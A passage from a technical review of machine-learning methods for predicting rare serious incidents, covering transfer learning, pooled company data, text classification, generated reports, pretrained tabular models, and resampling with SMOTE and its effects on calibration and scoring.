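This version pulls the weights towards their source values instead of towards zero. A very large λ leaves the source model unchanged, and λ = 0 removes the source's influence. With neural networks, researchers usually get a similar effect by starting from the source weights and training briefly on the target, or by retraining only the last layer.

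If the target database has very few rare cases, it may be safe to adjust only the intercept b₀, which moves all the predicted probabilities up or down together. The intercept is one parameter, so a dozen or so rare cases would satisfy the rule of ten events per variable.

Transfer assumes that the features are related to the outcome in the same way in both databases. If the databases differ in how common the rare class is, but the cases within each class look alike, the source model still ranks the target cases correctly, and a new intercept or threshold corrects for the difference in frequency. If the features are related to the outcome differently, the ranking is wrong and changing the threshold cannot fix it. For example, if most fatal releases came from storage tanks in the source but from reactors in the target, the source model would give its highest probabilities to the wrong incidents,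 and could do worse than a model trained on the few target cases alone.

### The ammonia-plant study

Tamascelli and colleagues attempted this kind of transfer in the ammonia study that supplied the confusion matrix in the first section. They wanted to predict the severity of accidents at ammonia plants but knew of no dedicated database, so they built one with 140 events. The largest sources were the US National Response Center (39 events), an American Institute of Chemical Engineers manual on ammonia plant safety (31), eMARS (21) and ARIA (12). More than 80% of the events harmed nobody.

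The team trained a linear model and a deep neural network on all of MHIDAS and tested them on 128 of the ammonia events. Each model consisted of separate yes-or-no classifiers for no deaths, 1 to 10 deaths and 10 to 100 deaths, and another three for injuries.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the network found none of the 14 accidents with one to ten deaths. At 0.317, it found the eight shown in the confusion matrix, with 20 false alarms. All 28 flagged incidents had probabilities between 0.317 and 0.341, so raising the threshold by only 0.024 would have left none flagged. An engineer who had to set the threshold before seeing the results would have needed luck to choose one in this range.

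The ranking still contained some information. The 28 incidents it picked out of 128 included eight of the 14 fatal ones, while a random pick of 28 would include about three. Some of the false alarms were also reasonable. Six of them had injured between one and ten people, and another had released 10 to 100 tons of ammonia without hurting anyone.

The linear model again scored higher on a scale that rewards success in the most serious classes, by 68 points to 41 for deaths and 55 to 50 for injuries. But those classes contained only one accident with more than ten deaths and three with more than ten injuries, so a few events strongly influenced the ranking. A model that never predicted more than ten deaths was right about 127 of the 128 events but missed the deadliest accident.

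As in the earlier MHIDAS study, the team presented results for the training length that did best on the test events. The best length ranged from 200 to 200,000 steps, depending on the model and the class, and a user could not have known it in advance.

Tamascelli and colleagues suggest that missing data reduced the network's performance more. The ammonia records have more gaps than MHIDAS, and over 20% of them list no cause. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. They also did not tune the network's layers or other settings.

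Eleven of the 140 events came from MHIDAS. The team may have left them out of the 128 it scored, since it reports that the model had no prior knowledge of the test events. Accidents listed under other sources can still be in MHIDAS, because the team listed each duplicate under the source that described it most fully.

The study skipped the third step of transfer learning. The researchers moved the threshold but did not retrain any weights on ammonia accidents, and proposed retraining as future work. They also did not train a model on the ammonia events alone for comparison. The results therefore show that a model trained on general chemical accidents can still rank ammonia accidents to some extent, but not that using MHIDAS is better than training on the ammonia records alone.

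### Pooling records from several companies

Companies can also combine their records and train a single model. Pooling reduces random error but can introduce bias. Suppose 20% of one type of release at a company cause injuries, and the company has 30 such releases on record. Its own estimate of that share has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points. An estimate from a pool of 3,000 releases has a standard error of less than one point, but if the share in the pool is 12%, it will be wrong by about eight points, slightly more than the standard error of the company's own estimate. If the share in the pool is 17%, the pooled estimate will be wrong by only about three points, which makes it much better than the company's own.

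Tixier and Hallowell (2023), in *Safer Together*, measured this trade-off with 57,262 accidents from nine companies in construction, oil and gas, and electricity transmission and distribution. A program based on rules and word lists extracted about 90 attributes, such as "ladder", "welding" or "poor visibility", from the written reports. The attributes all describe conditions observable before the accident, so the models avoid one weakness of the MHIDAS studies, which used inputs known only afterwards.

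The researchers trained random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines to predict five outcomes, including the severity of the injury and the part of the body affected. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 41 of 50 comparisons, a model trained on data pooled across companies beat the company's own best model on that company's test cases. The average gain in those 41 was 4.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The pooled models also distinguished between more categories, which is a harder task.

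The count of 41 favors pooling, because each comparison used the best of up to ten pooled variants, some of which also included the company's own model. When scores were averaged over companies, only 48 of the 150 scores for pooled variants were higher than the company-specific score. For severity, the best pooled variant scored higher than the company-specific model in electricity (43.9 against 40.8) but lower in construction (31.8 against 35.3) and in oil and gas (31.4 against 33.9).

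Results were mixed for the two smallest companies, although small companies should gain the most from pooling. Pooling improved predictions for all five outcomes at the company with 2,225 accidents, but for only one of three outcomes at the company with 1,965.

Tixier and Hallowell also blended the predictions of pooled and company-specific models and searched for the best weights. The best weight was almost always 0.9 or more for the company-specific model, but ranged from 0.1 to 1 for the pooled model. A company's own records were nearly always useful, while the value of adding other companies' records depended on the company and the outcome. Blending is therefore a reasonable safeguard when companies may differ.

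These results are weak evidence about disasters. The severity scale runs from report-only cases to lost working time and has no category for deaths. The energy-source models also left out electricity, pressure and radiation, which had only 181, 296 and 166 cases across all nine large companies, too few for the study's design.

Pooling also requires the companies to use each code in the same way. The nine companies used different variables and category names, which a neutral research team had to translate into one scheme. If one company would label a case "medical" and another would label the same case "first aid", pooling adds contradictory labels as well as more examples.

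### Classifying written reports

Coded attributes leave out much of what an investigator wrote. A text classifier works from the report itself, after turning it into numbers. The simplest way is to count words and give more weight to the unusual ones. A common formula, called TF-IDF, is

weight of a word = (times it occurs in the report) × ln(all reports / reports containing the word)

A word that occurs in every report gets a weight of zero, while rarer words such as "flange" or "chlorine" get high weights. A logistic regression can use these weights as features.

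Word counts treat "leak" and "escape" as unrelated. A pretrained language model, which has been trained on large amounts of general text, can represent them as similar. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can keep the language model frozen and train a small classifier on the embeddings, or fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its weights using the labelled reports. They can also skip training and prompt a chatbot-style model to name the category. The pretraining text may include accounts of a famous accident, which would make a test on that accident too easy.

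Neural networks without such pretraining often gained little from using word order or meaning. Bando and Tanaka (2021), in *Attempt to Predict Failure Case Classification in a Failure Database*, classified 2,585 failures of Japanese communication and financial computer systems. A network using word counts put 92.4% of 200 test cases in the right detailed class, while two networks using word vectors reached 89.8% and 84.4%. Two classes, with seven and nine records, had no test cases, so the 92.4% does not cover them.

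In a larger aviation study, *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight*, Turhan and Wasswa (2025) also trained two networks on 27,000 reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board to identify the phase of flight, such as take-off or landing. Both networks exceeded 68% accuracy. Turhan and Wasswa compare this with 14% for random guessing among seven classes, but always choosing the most common phase would score higher than 14% if some phases have more reports than others.

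Researchers can also code text reports by hand. *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Siow, 2025) turned 475 aviation reports into 61 yes-or-no features and trained models to separate "serious incidents", which countries must investigate, from ordinary incidents. Over 100 random splits with about 95 test cases each, a random forest averaged 77% accuracy and logistic regression 74%. Always answering "incident" would have scored about 60%. The two classes were nearly balanced, so these results don't show how well the models would predict a rare class.

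Siow's tool also has a gap between source and target. Its training features came from finished investigations, but investigators would use it just after an event, when they know much less. If a feature is blank because nobody has checked it yet, the model will treat it as absent.

Labelling text takes a lot of expert time. Inoue and colleagues started with 18,171 high-pressure gas incidents, but their specialists marked the substances, equipment, causes and effects in only 970. The specialists agreed more on these labels (Fleiss' kappa was 0.814 for substances, equipment and similar terms, and 0.764 for causes and effects) than on the overall codes discussed in the first section (0.541). Marking details stated in a report is apparently easier to do consistently than classifying the incident.

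### From one industrial sector to another

All the companies in the pooling study had contributed training data, so it did not test a model on an unfamiliar organisation. Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on French accident reports in *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*. They divided each report into short statements of fact, and their models classified each statement as describing the work situation, an unfavourable condition, the accident itself or its consequences.

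The team trained and tuned the models on 42,244 statements from 6,040 construction accidents. It then applied them unchanged to accidents in metallurgy, in chemistry and plastics, and at an industrial cleaning company. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average recall across the four classes. Guessing would score 25%. The construction column comes from cross-validation.

| Method | Construction | Metallurgy | Chemistry and plastics | Cleaning company |
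|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, random forest | 67.5% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 41.2% |
| Word counts, logistic regression | 83.9% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Frozen language model, logistic regression | 86.3% | 81.7% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 81.3% |

Excluding the random forest, scores fell by three to seven points when the models were applied to metallurgy or chemistry. They fell by 11 to 17 points for the cleaning company. The first three groups of reports came from the same national database, while the company wrote its own, with about two statements per report instead of seven. The company also worked in a different sector, so the effect of the sector cannot be separated from that of the reporting style. Still, the results suggest that an engineer should expect a larger drop when the people writing the reports change than when only the industry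 does.

With its weights frozen, the language model did only slightly better than word counts, and no better at the cleaning company. Fine-tuning it worked much better than word counts but relied on tens of thousands of labelled statements. Two experts independently labelled about 80,000 statements for the study as a whole, far more than most owners of a small incident database could manage. The task was also easier than predicting severity, because the answer is usually in the statement. Yapi and colleagues show that a model can learn to organise accident reports from other sectors, which would help to build a larger coded database, but not that it can predict which accidents will be fatal.

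### Generating reports for rare classes

If a class has too few reports, a language model can write more. Chen and Dou (2025), in *ABEX-RAT*, tried this with 4,770 construction accident reports from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), divided into seven types of accident. Their method works as follows:

1. A large language model shortens each report to a summary. Its instructions name the accident category and the key concepts to keep.
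2. A second language model expands the summary into new reports with different wording. The number of new reports per original is roughly λ × (size of the largest class) / (size of this class), where λ is at most 1. With λ = 1, a class one-tenth the size of the largest would get ten new reports for each original.
3. A frozen language model converts all the reports into embeddings.
4. A small neural network learns to classify the embeddings. In about half of the training steps, it also has to classify versions that the program has shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the error.

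Chen and Dou trained on 80% of the reports, validated on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%, about 477 reports. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven classes, so small classes count as much as large ones.

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Six language models of about eight billion parameters, prompted without training | 40.2–61.7 |
| One of these models after fine-tuning | 58.7 |
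| FastText, a simple classifier based on word vectors | 68.4 |
| ABEX-RAT without generated reports | 74.1 |
| ABEX-RAT without the shifted embeddings | 86.7 |
| BERT, an older and smaller language model, fine-tuned | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, fine-tuned | 89.7 |
| Complete ABEX-RAT | 90.3 |

Adding the generated reports raised this method's score by 16 points. But RoBERTa, with ordinary fine-tuning on the original reports, came within 0.6 points of the full method. The generated text seems mainly to have compensated for a weakness of the frozen embeddings, which fine-tuning a modest language model also overcame. The prompted models' low scores are a poor guide to how the much larger models available in late 2026 would perform.

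Recall was 91.3% for fires and explosions, the rarest class. Chen and Dou do not give the number of test cases, but 21 out of 23 would produce this figure. With 23 cases, missing two more fires would lower the macro-F1 by roughly 0.7 points, more than the method's lead over RoBERTa. A class with 23 test cases in a 10% sample would have around 230 reports in total, many more than the rarest classes in most industrial collections.

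Generated reports reword the recorded accidents but don't add new ones. In one of the examples, sparks from a torch ignite gas left in a pipe, and the new version describes hot work on a pipeline that sets off a flash fire. A classifier can learn from this that the two descriptions mean the same thing, but it can't learn about fires that start in other ways, because both versions come from the same accident. The method assumes that future cases differ from the recorded ones mostly in how people describe them. If they differ in what happened, a class with 20 fires still provides only 20 examples of how fires happen, however many reports describe them. The same limit applies to artificial cases built from numerical attributes, which the next section covers.

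### Pretrained models for tables

Many incident databases contain only a table of numbers and codes, with no useful text. Since about 2022, researchers have also pretrained neural networks for this kind of data. The best known is TabPFN, whose third version appeared in May 2026.

TabPFN is pretrained on artificial tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains how a program generates each table. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, fills in the starting variables with random values, and calculates the others from them using many kinds of formula. It then picks some variables as features and one as the label. TabPFN is given the labels of some rows and trained to predict the rest. Over a vast number of such tables, it learns a general procedure for predicting missing labels from labelled rows.

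To use the model, an engineer gives it the whole training table, including the labels, together with the new cases. The network's weights do not change. It compares the new cases with the training rows and returns probabilities in one pass, which approximates a calculation from Bayesian statistics:

P(class | new case, table) = Σ P(class | new case, rule) × P(rule | table)

The sum runs over all the rules that could have generated the table, with more weight on rules that fit the training rows better. Pretraining lets TabPFN produce nearly the same answer without listing the rules. With few rows, many rules remain plausible, and averaging over them should keep the predictions from becoming too extreme.

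The last stage of TabPFN-3's calculation is easy to interpret. The network weights every training row by its relevance to the new case, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a class is the total weight of the rows in that class. With the IEC TC 10 transformer faults, for example, the probability of a partial discharge would be the total weight of the nine partial-discharge rows. TabPFN-3 also accepts empty cells and records where they are, which is convenient for incident data.

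Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, tested TabPFN-3 on six real tables with 102 to 322 rows, about the size of the rockburst and transformer collections. It had the best average AUC when it combined 32 versions of its predictions. But the tables were mostly biomedical, with 1,117 to 22,215 features each, and the main difficulty was finding the few useful features. The result therefore only partly applies to an incident table with six gas or rock measurements.

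In tests by other researchers, TabPFN-3 had a modest advantage on small tables. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares it with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against 0.828 on a diabetes table, 0.901 against 0.885 on heart disease and 0.995 against 0.988 on breast cancer. All three differences are smaller than the variation between repeated tests. XGBoost scored about 0.03 higher on two tables from intensive-care databases.

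In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3's relative advantage over CatBoost, another boosting program, shrank by 1.3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of loan records. The choice between pretrained models seems to matter less, since *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that its model and a version of TabPFN-2.5 perform about equally on tables with fewer than 10,000 rows.

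The method works only if the real table resembles the artificial ones closely enough for the learned procedure to apply. When it doesn't, a much simpler model can predict better. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) lists results for dozens of tables. On one with breast-cancer data, a basic TabPFN model had an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.852 for logistic regression. On a table of piracy data, TabPFN's AUC was 0.604 and logistic regression's was 0.770. Users can't tell from TabPFN's predictions alone that a simpler model would do better, so they need to compare the two on held-out cases.

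For a collection like the 254 rockbursts, TabPFN is worth testing alongside a penalised regression, because it needs no training and little tuning. Its free licence covers research and evaluation, but using its predictions to run a plant requires a commercial licence. TabPFN was pretrained on artificial tables, which contain no information about rock, oil or ammonia. All its information about partial discharges therefore comes from the nine recorded cases, though it can make better use of them than a network trained from scratch.

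## What class imbalance does to training, and what resampling changes

Serious incidents are usually few in number and a small share of the database. Many researchers respond by resampling, changing the mix of classes in the training data by removing common cases, copying rare ones or constructing artificial ones. Resampling makes a classifier predict the rare class more often. Lowering the decision threshold usually has the same effect and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

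### Why classifiers neglect a rare class

Training usually minimises the average error over all records, and a rare class contributes little to that average. Suppose a database has 1,000 releases, ten of them fatal, and that five of the fatal releases and 20 of the others happened indoors. An indoor release is then about 40 times as likely to be fatal as an outdoor one (5 in 25 against 5 in 975). But a classifier that labels every indoor release "fatal" makes 25 errors, while one that never predicts a death makes only ten. A model trained to make as few errors as possible will therefore ignore whether a release happened indoors.

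The same effect can occur with real data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography data set on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, but always answering "normal" would have been 97.68% accurate.

A model that predicts probabilities can avoid this mistake. Logistic regression, boosted trees and most neural networks minimise the log loss, which for each record is −ln(probability given to its true class). On average this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so imbalance need not do harm, as Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) explain in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* In the example, the best predictions are 20% for indoor releases and 0.5% for outdoor ones. The 20% is a useful warning, but it is below the default threshold of 50%. The deep network trained on MHIDAS had the same problem, which is why it found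 far more of the accidents with one to ten deaths at a lower threshold.

### A small share and a small number

The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. It is 99 in the example above, and does not depend on the total number of cases. A set of ten fatal and ten harmless releases is balanced but still too small for almost any model. Zhao and colleagues treat imbalance and small sample size as separate conditions, and note that models can do well despite a high ratio if the classes are clearly separated.

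Most engineering collections are only mildly imbalanced. The imbalance ratio is 2.5 for the 254 rockbursts, 2.6 for the 592 merged transformer faults and 5.3 for the IEC TC 10 faults. Their main problem is that they have too few cases. MHIDAS also has too few cases, and its imbalance is more serious.

Resampling changes the share of rare cases but adds no observations. For the 20 faulty and 1,000 healthy machines discussed earlier, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.23σ. If an engineer duplicates the faulty records until each appears 50 times, software that treats the copies as separate machines will calculate a standard error of σ√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.045σ. The real uncertainty is still 0.23σ, so the software overstates the precision fivefold.

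### Removing, copying and weighting cases

Random undersampling discards cases from the larger class until both classes are the same size. In the example, it leaves ten fatal and ten non-fatal releases. Since only 2% of the non-fatal releases happened indoors, there is about an 80% chance that none of the ten did, in which case every indoor release in the training data is fatal. Averaging the predictions of models trained on many random draws reduces the influence of luck, but each model still learns from only 20 cases.

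In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) undersampled a table with 34 rare cases among 2,417, leaving about 50 training cases. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies grew from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because another balanced sample of the same size gave a gap of 0.397. But drawing that sample is also undersampling, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small training set from that of the balanced mix. A model trained on a 50:50 mix that learned nothing to distinguish the cases would predict 50% for every case. With a true base rate of 1.4%, that would produce a gap of 0.486, so the changed mix could account for most of the increase.

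Random oversampling copies rare cases until the classes are equal. It keeps all the data, but a flexible model can fit the copies exactly. For logistic regression, copying is equivalent to using class weights, which multiply each case's contribution to the training loss. Berthe, Druilhet and Léger (2023), in *Prediction model for rare events in longitudinal follow-up and resampling methods*, write the quantity that training maximises as

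Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ (over rare cases) + Σ wᵢ ln(1 − pᵢ) (over other cases)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the rare class and wᵢ is the number of copies. Giving each fatal release a weight of 99 has the same effect as including it 99 times, without a larger table. It also has the same drawback, which is that one miscoded fatal release counts as much as 99 ordinary ones.

### SMOTE

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, constructs artificial cases instead of copying real ones. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) introduced it in *SMOTE*. For each rare case x, the program finds the nearest other cases in the rare class, usually five, and picks one at random. It then places a new case on the line between the two:

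new case = x + a(neighbour − x)

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one strong rockburst occurred at a stress of 40 megapascals in rock with a compressive strength of 80, and its neighbour at a stress of 90 in rock with a strength of 120. With a = 0.4, the artificial rockburst has a stress of 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 60 and a strength of 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 96.

Copying rare cases tends to lead a decision tree to form small, specific regions around them. Chawla and colleagues designed SMOTE to avoid this by spreading new cases between the originals, which makes the regions larger. On the mammography data, heavy oversampling with SMOTE produced smaller trees than copying did, and those trees correctly classified more of the rare cases.

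SMOTE treats any point between two rare cases as belonging to the rare class, which is often wrong when rare cases are isolated. Berthe and colleagues used logistic regression to predict muscle injuries in a professional football team. SMOTE lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.62 because lines between distant injuries ran through clusters of uninjured players. Random oversampling, which copies existing rare cases, raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.78. But the test season had only 16 injuries, and the researchers chose the amount of copying by its results on that same season, so the gain may be luck.

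Overlapping classes cause similar problems. On census data about adults, Chawla and colleagues found that SMOTE did no better than plain undersampling. They suggest this happened because the rare class was so spread out that many of SMOTE's artificial cases fell among cases of the common class.

Interpolation can also produce impossible records. One feature in the rockburst collection is the ratio of stress to strength, which is 0.5 for the first rockburst above and 0.75 for the second. SMOTE would give the new case a ratio of 0.6, but dividing its stress by its strength gives 60/96, or 0.625. Calculating the ratios after oversampling avoids this contradiction.

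Coded attributes, which make up most of an incident database, are harder to fix. If one release came from a pump and its neighbour from a tank, SMOTE can construct a release that is 60% pump and 40% tank. It can also interpolate between a real code and the placeholder for "not available". Chawla and colleagues proposed two adaptations:

- SMOTE-NC handles tables that mix numbers and codes. It interpolates the numbers and gives each coded attribute the value most common among the neighbours. When it looks for neighbours, it adds a fixed distance for every code that differs.
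- SMOTE-N handles tables that contain only codes. It sets each attribute by majority vote among a case and its neighbours.

Voting always produces valid codes, but it can combine a substance, a cause and a type of equipment that never occurred together, and it tends to drop unusual codes. Chawla and colleagues did not test SMOTE-N, and they tested SMOTE-NC only on the census data, where it did worse than undersampling. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a re-test of published clinical models, also warns that SMOTE can create unrealistic combinations of categories or laboratory values.

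Artificial cases are also less varied than real ones. If SMOTE paired cases at random, each feature would have two-thirds of its original variance in the new cases, since the average of (1 − a)² + a² is 2/3. Only 36 lines join the nine partial discharges in the IEC TC 10 set, and every artificial case must lie on one of them. SMOTE's usual setting of five neighbours does not work for the five deadliest accidents in MHIDAS, because each has only four neighbours.

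Researchers have published more than 100 variants of SMOTE. Some concentrate new cases near the border between classes, and others delete suspicious cases afterwards. In the papers that propose them, the variants beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner, according to Intharah and colleagues. Their own test of nine simple variants found a much smaller advantage. With random forests and boosted trees, the median difference from SMOTE was at most 0.002, both in AUC and in the area under the precision-recall curve.

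### Generative models

Generative models learn the distribution of the rare class and draw new cases from it. One such model, the variational autoencoder, uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a record into a mean μ and a spread σ for each of a few hidden quantities. For each quantity, the program draws a value z = μ + εσ, with ε from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder converts these values back into a record. Training minimises the difference between the original and the reconstructed record, plus a penalty that keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal. After training, the decoder turns random normal numbers into new records.

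Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 537 cases from the literature for *Imbalanced rock burst assessment using variational autoencoder-enhanced gradient boosting algorithms and explainability*. Of these, 458 were rockbursts and 79 were not. A boosting model trained with cases generated by a variational autoencoder scored higher than one trained on the original data, and higher than versions that used SMOTE or two of its variants.

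The study enlarged the harmless class by generating cases without a rockburst. This makes a model more likely to classify a site as safe, which is more dangerous in a mine than making it more likely to predict a rockburst. The generator also had little data to learn from, since all its information about safe sites came from at most 79 records.

Broader tests do not favour generative models either. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Sakho and colleagues compared ten rebalancing methods, including deep generative ones, on 13 tabular datasets. On most of the datasets, strong classifiers did about as well without any rebalancing.

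### How resampling distorts probabilities

A model trained on resampled data learns the wrong base rate. In the example with ten fatal releases, if an engineer includes each of them 99 times, both classes have 990 records. The training data then contain 495 fatal indoor releases and 20 nonfatal ones. The model gives an indoor release a 96% probability of being fatal, when the true figure is 20%.

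Prior correction can undo this change. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case belongs to the rare class are the odds set by the mix of classes, multiplied by how much more common the case's features are in the rare class than in the others. Copying or randomly removing cases changes only the first factor. If τ is the share of rare cases in the training data and π is the true base rate, then

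true odds = model's odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [τ/(1 − τ)]

For a model trained on a 50:50 mix, τ/(1 − τ) is 1. At a true base rate of 1%, π/(1 − π) is 1/99, so the correction divides the model's odds by 99. An output of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of 1%, an output of 90% to 8.3%, and an output of 99% to 50%. For the indoor releases, the model's odds of 495/20 become 0.25, a probability of 20%, which is correct.

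The same formula applies when a database was unrepresentative from the start. Faults make up 80% of the transformer collection that Thavasilingam and Sivaraju assembled. If 1% of the transformers in a grid had a fault, an output of 80% from a model trained on that collection would correspond to a 1% probability of a fault in the grid. With more than two classes, an engineer multiplies each class's probability by its true share divided by its training share, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

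Prior correction does not work reliably for SMOTE, because interpolation changes the distribution of features within the rare class as well as its share of the training data. When Liu applied the correction to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096.

Another likely reason is that trees can confine copied or artificial cases to small regions, so predictions elsewhere hardly change and the formula overcorrects. In Liu's table with 34 rare cases, random oversampling to a 50:50 mix increased the gap only from 0.008 to 0.010. Logistic regression cannot isolate the copies, so its predictions shift by nearly the full amount.

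The alternative is recalibration, which fits a new conversion from the model's scores to probabilities using held-out cases with the original class mix. In Liu's tests, it reduced the average gap for SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021.

### Moving the threshold instead

Lowering the threshold can replace resampling. By the correction formula, an output of 50% from a model trained on a 50:50 mix corresponds to the true base rate. A 50% threshold after balancing therefore flags the same cases as a threshold at the base rate without balancing, provided that both models rank the cases in the same order. In the example, the unbalanced model at a threshold of 1% and the balanced model at 50% both flag the 25 indoor releases.

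van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this on real patients in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant, to train logistic regressions with and without resampling. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whatever they did. Without resampling, a threshold of 0.5 found about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Either resampling or a threshold of 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, changed these figures to roughly 70–75% and 75–80%.

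The resampled models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer, with log-odds that were too high by 1.32 to 1.50. Prior correction would lower them by almost the same amount, ln(0.808/0.192), or 1.44. In simulations with a base rate of 1%, the required correction was about 4.5 or more, and the formula gives ln 99, or 4.6.

Changing the threshold cannot improve a poor ranking, and it works only if the model produces usable scores. Some support vector machines output only a class, and a random forest may give many cases a probability of exactly zero. It is also hard to choose a threshold from a few rare cases, as the ammonia study showed. If the probabilities are accurate, an engineer can instead calculate the threshold from the costs of misses and false alarms.

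### Comparisons across many data sets

Elor and Averbuch-Elor compared the two remedies on 73 data sets. The table shows average F1 scores for four of their seven classifiers, including the boosting programs XGBoost and CatBoost. The resampled models used a threshold of 0.5.

| Classifier | No resampling, threshold 0.5 | No resampling, tuned threshold | Random oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
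| Plain neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.398 | 0.411 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.513 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.529 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, SMOTE clearly improves on no resampling. For the tree-based models, tuning the threshold or simply copying minority-class cases works as well. A study that compares SMOTE only with an untreated model at that threshold will therefore find a benefit even if SMOTE has not improved the model's ability to tell the classes apart.

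Intharah and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. SMOTE did better than training without resampling in 83.5% of their comparisons when they scored the predicted classes by the geometric mean of the recall for each class. It did better in only 49.7% of comparisons on AUC and 34.3% on the area under the precision-recall curve, neither of which depends on a threshold. It made the predicted probabilities less accurate in 470 of 636 comparisons. They also tested TabPFN-3.5, a newer version of the pretrained model described in the previous section. SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017, so there is little reason to combine the two.

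Evidence on calibration comes mostly from medicine. Intharah and colleagues found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found it worse with oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results. *Tipping the Balance* also reports that rebalancing commonly degraded calibration, sometimes dramatically. The same mathematics applies to accident data, but few engineers have checked calibration there. Intharah and colleagues also read 110 applications of SMOTE from many fields in full. Only nine compared it with class weights or a tuned threshold, and two assessed calibration. Forty-six oversampled before splitting off the test data, which inflates test scores.

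These results weaken the case for resampling in rockburst and transformer studies. Lin and colleagues showed that one way of adding rockburst cases can beat another, but outscoring SMOTE is not evidence of an advantage over a tuned threshold. Thavasilingam and Sivaraju resampled their merged transformer faults, but equalising the largest and smallest classes changes the odds between them by a factor of only 2.6. An engineer could make the same change by multiplying the predicted probabilities. Any further benefit would have to come from a better ranking, which the broader tests rarely found with strong classifiers.

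### The case for resampling

SMOTE has improved the ranking in some large tests. In a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 data sets, which Intharah and colleagues review, it raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. Elor and Averbuch-Elor object that Kovács used weak classifiers and chose the oversampling settings by their results on the test data.

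Their own results still support resampling for some models. SMOTE raised the average AUC of the plain neural network from 0.67 to 0.80, and random oversampling did almost as well, possibly because a model that cannot fit all the data well has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other, and resampling gives the rare class more weight. But CatBoost reached 0.89 without resampling, so switching classifiers helped more than resampling did.

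In the original SMOTE paper, Chawla and colleagues found that a decision tree trained with SMOTE and undersampling on a set of speech sounds did better than one with adjusted thresholds at every trade-off between recall and false alarms. This result favours SMOTE, but it comes from one data set with 1,586 rare cases and a type of model that boosted trees have since surpassed.

Resampling is also reasonable when a user cannot change the threshold, for instance in old software that outputs only a class. Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend simple copying in that case for strong classifiers. Resampling may also be reasonable for problems with several classes. R. Liu and Luo (2026), cited by Intharah and colleagues, benchmarked more than 40 methods and found resampling more competitive with several classes than with two. That could matter for transformer faults, where choosing a separate threshold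 for each of five or six types is awkward.

Liu defends SMOTE by arguing that its effect on calibration is small and easy to repair. In Liu's tests, SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.061, and raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.867. But four of the five data sets had imbalance ratios of 3.2 or less, so they had little imbalance to correct. Recalibration also reduced the AUC to 0.848, slightly below that of the model without SMOTE, partly because it set aside 30% of the training data. In the table with 34 rare cases, the same share would be about eight of the 27 available for training.

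## Which scores hide failure on the rare class

A classifier can miss every case in the rare class and still be almost perfectly accurate. The ammonia-plant model that never predicted more than ten deaths was 99.2% accurate, although it missed the deadliest accident. Tamascelli and colleagues point out that accuracy tended to rise with the severity of the class, because more severe classes were rarer and "no" was correct more often.

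### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published three months of tornado forecasts for 18 districts. Murphy (1996) adds up the results in *The Finley Affair*. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He forecast no tornado 2,703 times and missed 23 tornadoes. In total, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied that Finley would have been correct 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado.

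Finley's forecasts were still useful, because his 100 warnings caught 28 of 51 tornadoes and 100 random warnings would have caught about two. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed measuring this skill as recall minus the false-alarm rate. Finley scores 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523, while anyone who always makes the same forecast scores zero. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed another score, on which Finley got 0.142. Both scores are still used under other names.

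### Five scores for one confusion matrix

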